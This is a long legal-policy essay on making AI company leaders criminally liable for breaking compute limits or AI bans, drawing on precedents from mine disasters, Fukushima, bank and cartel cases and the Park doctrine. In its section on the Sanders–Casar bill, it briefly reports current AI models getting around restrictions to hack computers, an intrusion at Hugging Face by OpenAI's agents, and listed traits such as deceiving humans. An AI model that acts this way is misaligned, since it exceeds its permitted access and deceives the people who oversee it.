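In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, whose chief executive, Don Blankenship, closely supervised production and received regular reports of safety violations. He had recorded many of his own phone calls, which prosecutors played at his trial.

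Prosecutors had unusually good evidence against Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, and they reached him partly by convicting his subordinates first. In December 2015 a jury found him guilty of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. The offense was a misdemeanor, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The jury acquitted him of charges concerning false statements to investors and regulators, which could have brought a much longer sentence. Three subordinates, who had less power over safety than he did, received longer sentences of between 21 and 42 months.

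The government did not charge Blankenship with causing the deaths, which would have required connecting his decisions to a particular explosion. The conspiracy charge required only an agreement to break safety rules. A compute limit would similarly let prosecutors charge a violation without proving that it caused harm, but a maximum sentence of one year would do little to deter someone expecting tens of millions of dollars.

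It is hard to tell whether the conviction made mines safer. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to about a dozen in 2015, but nearly all of that decline came before the verdict. Coal production was shrinking, and the government had increased inspections after the explosion.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the cooling systems at Tokyo Electric Power's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* reports that prosecutors twice declined to charge the company's executives, citing insufficient evidence. A panel of citizens overruled the prosecutors, as Japanese law allows, and court-appointed lawyers then charged three former executives with professional negligence over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after the evacuation.

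The case depended on whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. Government experts had published a long-term earthquake assessment in 2002, and in 2008 a subsidiary estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the plant. One of the executives, Sakae Muto, then asked a society of engineers to review the estimate instead of ordering protective measures. The defendants said they did not run daily operations and had trusted the people in charge of nuclear safety.

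The courts acquitted them. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, ruling that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to make a tsunami of that size foreseeable (Newsday, 2025). The third defendant had died the previous October. The trial ended with nobody held criminally responsible for the accident (The Japan Times, 2025).

A civil court had read much of the same evidence very differently. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court called the assessment scientifically reliable and Muto's delay "unforgivable", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned that judgment in 2025. Even with years to study the warnings, judges disagreed about whether they were good enough to act on. An executive accused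 of ignoring forecasts about a dangerous AI model could expect a similar dispute, which would probably help the defence in a criminal trial because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### Bankers after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis caused much wider losses, but American prosecutors convicted almost no senior figures at the largest banks. The exception usually cited is Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse executive who received 30 months in prison for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers, even though prosecutors had emails in which the managers privately doubted investments they were recommending to clients. This early defeat may have discouraged other cases.

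Part of the explanation is that reckless lending is not necessarily a crime. To prove fraud, prosecutors had to show that particular bankers knowingly deceived someone. Many buyers were professional investors who had received long written disclosures, and the bankers could say that lawyers, accountants and rating agencies had approved the deals. Senior executives were also far removed from the people who checked individual loans.

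The federal judge Jed Rakoff rejected much of this explanation. He argued that prosecutors could have used willful blindness against executives who avoided learning how bad the loans were, and that they had investigated hastily and settled with companies too quickly. Both accounts are probably partly right. Iceland appointed a special prosecutor for the crisis and imprisoned several senior bankers, including the former chief executive of Kaupthing, one of the country's largest banks, so convictions were possible where a government made them a priority. But the Icelandic cases often concerned market manipulation and improper loans, which are easier to prove than fraud in the sale of complicated securities.

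### Comparing prison with fines

None of this shows that prison works better than fines. Simpson and colleagues found a hint of the opposite for financial crimes, where punishing companies was associated with less offending and, in one set of studies, punishing individuals was associated with more. They had too few studies to draw a conclusion, and those studies did not compare a prison sentence with a fine for the same offense.

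There is also some evidence that fines can work without prison. The European Commission can fine cartels but cannot imprison anyone, and in 2006 it adopted tougher guidelines for setting fines. *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) uses data on 1,304 cartels around the world to compare how overcharges, the amounts by which cartels raise prices above the competitive level, changed in the European Union and elsewhere. The new guidelines seem to have reduced overcharges in Europe. The result is not conclusive, because the data include only discovered cartels and researchers estimated the overcharges by different methods.

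Where fines have failed, they may have been too small. Haucap and colleagues cite earlier research in which fines and damages averaged 18.9 percent of a cartel's sales, with a median of 4.9 percent, while the average overcharge was 27.8 percent. A typical cartel could therefore expect to make money even if caught. The failure of such fines does not show that prison would work better than a fine large enough to remove the profit.

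Governments also tend to change several things at once. The 2004 law that raised the maximum US prison sentence for price-fixing to ten years also raised the maximum fines and reduced the damages that companies in the leniency program had to pay. If cartels became rarer afterward, any of these changes could be the reason. Prosecutors usually bring charges where the evidence is strongest or the harm is greatest, which makes comparisons harder because the people they convict are not typical offenders.

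Researchers would find a compute limit even harder to study, because few companies can afford a training run near the frontier. Suppose there are 40 such companies, two break the limit each year, and inspectors catch one of the two. If the threat of prison halved the number of violations, inspectors would catch two or three companies in five years instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regulator might learn more by counting events that are much more common than convictions, such as companies stopping a run before it reaches the limit.

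## Proposals to make AI company leaders criminally answerable

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, could send people to prison for up to 20 years for building a forbidden AI system. Some narrower bills would also imprison individuals, while other proposals would punish only companies. Drafts of international treaties leave punishment to national law. Some proposals limit how much computation a developer may use, while others ban models that have certain abilities. This difference matters to prosecutors because a court can check how much computation was used much more easily than it can decide what a model is capable of.

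### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and impose three prohibitions.

Sanders and Casar's proposal includes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence,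 which usually means AI about as capable as a human. If he was right, the ban could have covered a product already on the market.

The bill the sponsors introduced three weeks later has a narrower definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system meets it if it outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

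However, the bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill, counts six such traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes others, including the abilities to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

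The remaining prohibition is a pause on advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips like the one described earlier would reach that total in about six days. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

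### Who could go to prison under the bill

The 20-year maximum applies to "persons", and the sponsors' summary does not distinguish chief executives from engineers. Entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which commonly means forced dissolution. Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the bans or the pause could also be punished. An engineer who split one training run into three parts of 4 × 10^24 operations to keep each below the limit would probably be circumventing the pause.

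Reason reports that the bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy systems with a precursor trait, even inside a company. This could cover many people who never train a model, such as investors who fund development and cloud providers, which might possess a model if they store its files. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes prison terms of up to 20 years only "in some cases".

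The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is fairly easy to apply to the pause, because a forecast can show that a run may pass 10^25 operations, but harder to apply to the precursor traits. Prosecutors would have to show that the person knew of a substantial risk that the model could, for example, deceive people, and the best evidence would often be the company's own safety tests. Thorough testing would therefore give a company's staff more of the knowledge that could convict them. The doctrine of willful blindness would cover managers who cancelled a test because they suspected the result, but not those who had never thought of running one.

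Sanders and Casar compare the AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the comparison is only roughly right. Under federal law, taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority carries 25 years to life in prison. A separate offense, helping the weapons program of a foreign terrorist group or a state that sponsors terrorism, has a 20-year maximum. Both offenses require at least knowledge, whereas people could receive the AI bill's sentence for recklessness.

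Few defendants would be likely to serve 20 years. In price-fixing cases, where the maximum is ten years, prison terms have averaged about ten months. If judges treated the AI offense the same way, the average would be under two years. They might be much harsher if they believed a defendant had endangered humanity, but that is hard to predict because nobody has ever been convicted of the crime.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

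The main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' own announcement described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether that is a "great" acceleration is debatable, but a system that automates research is covered however much it speeds up the work.

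The objection is well supported by the text, though the sponsors may not see it as a flaw. Casar said that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and the announcement cited recent incidents, including the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as evidence that such systems exist. Under the first summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers might get a chance to repair an existing model before anyone faced charges. If so, the statute should make this explicit, because otherwise a prosecutor could charge someone for possessing a banned system while repairing it.

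Another problem is fair notice. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Saying that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence is a prediction, and experts disagree widely about what leads there. The six listed traits help, but they raise questions of degree, since almost any chatbot can produce a deceptive sentence if a user asks for one. A threshold of 10^25 operations is much clearer, despite disputes over how to count them.

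Some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because developers abroad could continue. Casar replied that companies cannot simply make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". His reply answers the case for self-regulation but not the concern about foreign competitors. The bill addresses that concern by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, though neither would necessarily be in place when the pause began.

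The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. These promises suggest that the companies consider a pause possible in some circumstances, but they do not show that the companies would accept the government's judgment of when to pause, or that breaking such a promise deserves prison.

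Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill even though it could punish them. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe". Other AI safety advocates have been more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

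The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate and has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it, so a narrower version would need a definition precise enough for a criminal court.

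### What the treaty drafts would mean for individuals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor runs above 10^22 and restrict some kinds of AI research. The paper also discusses how governments might locate existing AI chips and introduce the agreement in stages.

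These limits are much lower than those in American laws and bills. The ban begins at a tenth of the computation that would trigger the Sanders and Casar pause, and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about six times the MIRI limit.

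A low limit changes who might commit the crime. Using the same assumptions as before about chip speed and capacity, it would take:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 days | About 10 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

A university or a small company might have access to 1,000 chips, so an offense based on the MIRI limit would cover many more people than the leaders of a few large AI companies. A research group with one eight-chip server could cross the monitoring threshold in five weeks. If governments attached prison terms to both thresholds, they would risk punishing academics for paperwork errors. They could more sensibly reserve prison for training runs above the ban threshold and impose modest fines for failing to report smaller ones.

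Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time unless something also slows research on algorithms. The restrictions on this research would be hard to enforce because a researcher can develop an algorithm without a large cluster, leaving little for inspectors to detect. Prosecutors might have to rely on papers, messages and testimony from colleagues.

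In the United States, punishing publication would also conflict with freedom of speech. The government faced a similar difficulty in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Nuclear weapon design was a much narrower subject than AI algorithms, which thousands of people study for ordinary commercial reasons.

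Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier draft treaty in 2023. Its main provision is a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. They also proposed emergency response plans, whistleblower protections and negotiations to set up an international enforcement agency.

Under either draft, each country's implementing law would determine whether an engineer or chief executive went to prison for exceeding the limit. Negotiators who wanted more uniform punishment could borrow from the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials. It requires each member state to make intentional bribery a crime and to set prison terms for individuals that are long enough to allow extradition, but leaves the exact sentence to national law. An AI treaty could define the forbidden training run and the required state of mind in the same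 way.

### Charging people after a particular harm

Florida is examining whether existing criminal law covers a harm that has already occurred, whereas the bans described so far would apply before a model hurt anyone. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT, and Uthmeier said a person who had given him the same answers would face a murder charge.

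That comparison does not by itself make anyone at OpenAI guilty. A charge of aiding the shooting would require intent, and an engineer who had never heard of the gunman could hardly have intended it. Prosecutors might instead charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires a reckless disregard for human life. They would probably need evidence of ignored warnings, as in *Knoller*, and proof that a particular employee's decision caused the deaths.

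Slabe's proposal from August 2026 would create a "failure to prevent" offense for companies, so that prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 contains an offense of this kind. A company is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Britain extended the approach to tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in 2025. With a similar offense for AI, the trial would center on whether the company had taken proper precautions, which is easier to examine than what any one person expected a model to do.

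An early British case shows a weakness of punishing only the company. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery. By then the firm was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. The courts could still imprison the director who had arranged the bribes and the man who took them, because bribery is a separate crime for individuals. Under the offense Slabe proposes, there might be nobody to imprison if an AI system caused the harm and no human had committed a crime.

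A legislature could adopt Slabe's offense and also make it a crime for managers to knowingly remove or disable the required safeguards. The company would then be liable for poor precautions in general, while individuals would face prison only for a decision that prosecutors could trace to them.

### Other bills, with and without prison terms

Some narrower bills also include long prison sentences. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed banning trade in AI technology with China and joint AI research with Chinese institutions. The bill relies on the penalties in existing export control law, which allow up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Critics pointed out that it might apply to Americans who downloaded a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, though prosecutors would have to prove that those people knew they were breaking the law.

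A Tennessee bill from December 2025, SB 1493, would originally have made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or murder, or to provide emotional support through open-ended conversations. Either act would have carried 15 to 60 years, Tennessee's range for felonies of this class. The knowledge requirement would have protected developers who made mistakes, but it would have done little for the many who openly and deliberately train AI to provide emotional support.

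Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, sets a maximum of five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offense depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so the developer of a general image model would not be guilty simply because a user misused it. That test would not work well for superintelligence, since most developers of a dangerous general-purpose model would not have built it to do harm.

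Other proposals rely on civil penalties or voluntary guidance. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing program or pay at least $1 million a day. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe at least $365 million, far more than California's $1 million maximum but less than the $1 billion gain in the earlier examples. A June 2026 proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also calls only for civil penalties. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

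With civil penalties, the government does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and employees may be more willing to explain what happened if they do not fear prison. But a civil penalty on a company does not solve the deterrence trap, especially for a start-up with valuable technology and little cash.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who is liable | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
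|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and advanced development during the pause | Any person or entity | Recklessness or worse | 20 years in prison; dissolution for entities |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; some AI research | States; individuals through national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
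| Miotti and Wasil draft treaty | AI systems above an agreed compute cap | States; individuals through national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Slabe's offense | Failing to prevent harm by AI | Companies | Inadequate precautions | No prison term |
| Hawley's China bill | AI trade and joint research with China | People and companies | Willfulness for criminal penalties | 20 years in prison |
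| Tennessee SB 1493, as filed | Training AI for listed purposes, including emotional support | Any person | Knowledge | 60 years in prison |
| Britain's Crime and Policing Bill | AI tools for making child sexual abuse images | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | Tool made or adapted for that purpose | 5 years in prison |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Avoiding federal testing of advanced models | Developers | None for the civil penalty | Civil penalty of at least $1 million a day |

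The Sanders and Casar bill combines a severe sentence, a low level of fault and, in its precursor ban, an unclear definition of the crime, and each makes the others harder to defend. A 20-year maximum would be easier to justify for someone who knowingly ordered a run above 10^25 operations than for someone who misjudged whether a model could "greatly accelerate" research. The sponsors could keep the precursor ban but have the new department enforce it by ordering companies to stop, and reserve prison for people who knowingly disobeyed. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a defendant received an order and defied it, not that the model was on its way to becoming superintelligent.

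## Writing the offense: which act, what state of mind, and which people

A legislature could make it a crime to disobey a regulator's order to stop training, but the regulator can give that order only if it knows about the training. Most drafters would therefore want at least one more offense, such as exceeding a compute limit, training without a license, evading monitoring or lying to the regulator. They would also have to decide what the defendant must have known and whom prosecutors can charge.

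### Choosing the forbidden act

Exceeding the limit is the obvious act to criminalize, since the limit exists to prevent it. But it is hard to prove against an individual, because several teams add to the total and honest estimates of it differ. A defendant whose run ended slightly over the limit can plausibly claim to have thought the run was legal.

A licensing offense avoids some of this. Prosecutors have to show that the run was large enough to need a license and that nobody had one. The regulator's files prove the second point. The regulator can attach conditions to a license, such as an automatic cutoff, and update them without new legislation.

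American courts are used to licensing offenses. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the defendant used other buyers to get pistols, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. The main weakness of a licensing offense is that it covers not only a company that hid a training run from the government but also one that renewed its license a week late, for which a civil fine would be enough.

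An evasion offense would punish people for disabling meters, moving chips to an unmonitored site or splitting up a run to disguise its size. The closest precedent is the American ban on "structuring", or splitting up cash transactions to avoid the reports banks must file on any above $10,000. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at several banks. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the statute required willfulness and prosecutors had not proved he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

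Evasion is usually good evidence of a guilty mind, because people rarely disable a meter by accident. But engineers can have ordinary reasons to split a training run, such as restarting it after a hardware failure, so prosecutors should have to prove that the defendant split it to hide the total compute.

### Why lies are easier to prove

Lying to the regulator is usually the easiest of these crimes to prove. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government faces up to five years in prison. The statement does not have to be under oath, and it is material if it could influence an official decision. Prosecutors can compare a dated document from a known person with the company's logs. They still have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, but they do not have to reconstruct who made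 which decision during weeks of training.

Section 1001 does not itself require anyone to report anything. A certification law requires a particular person to sign a statement about a report. The best-known example is Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of those requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

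AI companies could certify their use of compute in a similar way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between uses and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research to improve its models' capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. The proposal is meant to provide transparency and slow AI development, but a legislature could require an officer to sign the disclosure and make it a crime to knowingly sign a false one.

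An executive who signs a false certification can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him. A chief executive who signs whatever the head of pretraining submits could use the same defense.

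The wording of the certificate also matters. An officer who certifies that a run used 9.5 × 10^25 operations is giving an estimate, which might be an honest mistake. If the certificate instead states that 50,000 chips of a certain type ran for 1,400 hours, an inspector can check those facts and the regulator can calculate the total itself.

False-statement offenses do not cover a company that openly tells the regulator it is exceeding the limit and carries on. To deter such a company, the legislature also has to punish the run itself.

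### Why a fixed number dates quickly

A statute that punishes the training run itself needs a compute threshold, and progress in algorithms makes any fixed threshold obsolete. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a fifth each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would then let developers train models far more capable than those that worried the legislature.

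California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. It expects the lower figure to cover more of its own models, which makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors.

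The disclosure also worries people who want compute treaties. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. backslashN adds that dangerous models may soon need too little compute for monitors to track. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Compute still matters, but a compute threshold in a criminal statute may be out of date before the first trial.

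The drafter can let the regulator update the number. Congress gave the attorney general a similar power over drugs, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The attorney general can temporarily add a new drug to the list of banned substances, and people who then make it can go to prison without a new act of Congress. The regulator would have to publish each change before it took effect, because American law forbids punishing conduct that was legal when it occurred.

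### Why a capability test is too vague

Another way to keep up with progress is to regulate what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

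One drawback is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures are not comparable. A criminal law would need a standard test, and a developer might learn that a model had failed the test only after training the model.

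Direct tests of capability are no easier to write into law. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point always represents the same improvement, the way each degree does on a thermometer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models are approaching the top scores on tests that developers had used to show that a model was not dangerous. If every model passes the hardest test available, a defendant cannot show that a model was below the legal line.

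American courts are wary of sending people to prison under standards like these. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had tried for years to apply the phrase without agreeing on what it covered. A criminal ban on training a model with a "serious potential" to escape human control would probably run into the same difficulty.

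Rules for slowing AI development often deliberately cover too much. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. That is sensible for a regulator allocating compute, but criminal courts resolve genuine ambiguities in the defendant's favor. A legislature can still use capability tests, but mainly to help the regulator decide when to lower the compute limit or order a particular company to stop.

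### Choosing the state of mind

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law against smuggling advanced AI chips, allows prison sentences of up to 20 years only for willful violations. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove that the defendant knew which regulation they were breaking. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for the same violations without proving willfulness.

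A willfulness requirement protects people who did not know the rules, which matters most for small organizations. A university group that had never heard of a compute limit would not be guilty. A large AI company has lawyers who follow every new rule, so its executives could rarely claim ignorance of the limit, but they could more plausibly claim that they had misunderstood how to count compute. If the law left it unclear whether synthetic training data counts toward the total, an executive who honestly relied on a lawyer's reading would probably be acquitted. A regulator can weaken that defense by publishing clear counting rules and sending them to every company with a large cluster.

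A law that requires only knowledge removes that defense, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew how large the run was. A recklessness standard is useful against people who avoid finding out the exact figure, but it puts more pressure on engineers who work with uncertain forecasts.

A negligence standard extends liability further. The Clean Water Act allows up to a year in prison for negligent pollution and up to three years for knowing pollution. In the 1990s prosecutors charged Edward Hanousek, who supervised track work for a railroad in Alaska, with the negligence offense. A worker on his project had struck an oil pipeline with a backhoe while Hanousek was off duty at home. The company had stopped protecting the pipeline along much of the work site, and Hanousek was responsible for safety there. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house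 and a $5,000 fine. Under a similar AI offense, a head of pretraining could go to prison for failing to set a cutoff on a run that a subordinate later mishandled.

### Dotterweich, Park and DeCoster

The responsible corporate officer doctrine extends personal liability furthest, and its three main cases are a good guide to how far an AI law could take it.

Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabeled or below standard. The jury convicted him but not the company, and the court fined him $500 on each of three counts and sentenced him to 60 days of probation. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4. It reasoned that the public cannot protect itself against bad drugs, so the law can place the risk on people who have a "responsible share" in shipping them.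 It declined to define which employees have such a share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration warned him in writing about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and there were still rodents when the inspectors returned in March 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that largely the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities, so the first warning had given him reason to doubt them. The court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

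Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible officers, and the government agreed that it had found no evidence that they knew the eggs they sold were contaminated. The trial judge still sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They had left eggs untested despite repeated positive tests in their barns and hens, and the judge found that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

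In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority read *Park* as requiring negligence, and agreed only because the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge thought that imprisoning them without proof of a guilty mind violated the Constitution. According to FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?*, all three judges seemed to agree that the state cannot imprison an officer merely because a subordinate committed a crime, and that the officer must have failed in a duty of their own.

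Courts tie liability without a guilty mind to light penalties because a heavy sentence marks a person as seriously blameworthy, which is unfair to someone who may have done nothing wrong. The Eighth Circuit asked whether the penalty was "relatively small", whether the conviction would gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and whether Congress had intended to punish people without proof of intent. It considered a one-year maximum prison sentence small enough, and contrasted it with a felony's two-year maximum, which another appeals court had ruled was not.

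In the United States, a misdemeanor with a one-year maximum can probably apply to an officer who did not know about an illegal run but should have prevented it. Judges would almost certainly reject a 20-year sentence imposed on the same basis or interpret the statute as requiring knowledge.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offenses for AI developers, covering public harm and systemic risks, and offenses requiring intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The strict liability offenses would work better against companies, which cannot go to prison. Slabe would keep strict liability for simple duties, such as filing a report on time.

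| State of mind | Example of an existing offense | Maximum prison term | What prosecutors would have to prove under a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willfulness | Breaking US export controls | 20 years | The defendant knew the run would be too large and that this was illegal |
| Knowledge | Certifying a false financial report | 10 years | The defendant knew the run would be too large |
| Recklessness | Making a decision that causes a British bank to fail | 7 years | The defendant knew of a serious risk of an overrun and unreasonably took it |
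| Negligence | Polluting American waters | 1 year | A careful person in the same job would have prevented the overrun |
| No proof of fault | Shipping contaminated food in the US | 1 year | The run was too large and the defendant was responsible for it |

### Every participant, or only those in charge

A statute that punishes "any person" who takes part in an illegal run gives prosecutors the most choice. They can charge junior employees and offer them leniency for testifying against their superiors. But hundreds of people may work on a large model, and most have no say in its size. Krook describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Making every participant guilty solves this in theory, but prosecutors would then have to decide whom to charge, and they might choose whoever was easiest to convict.

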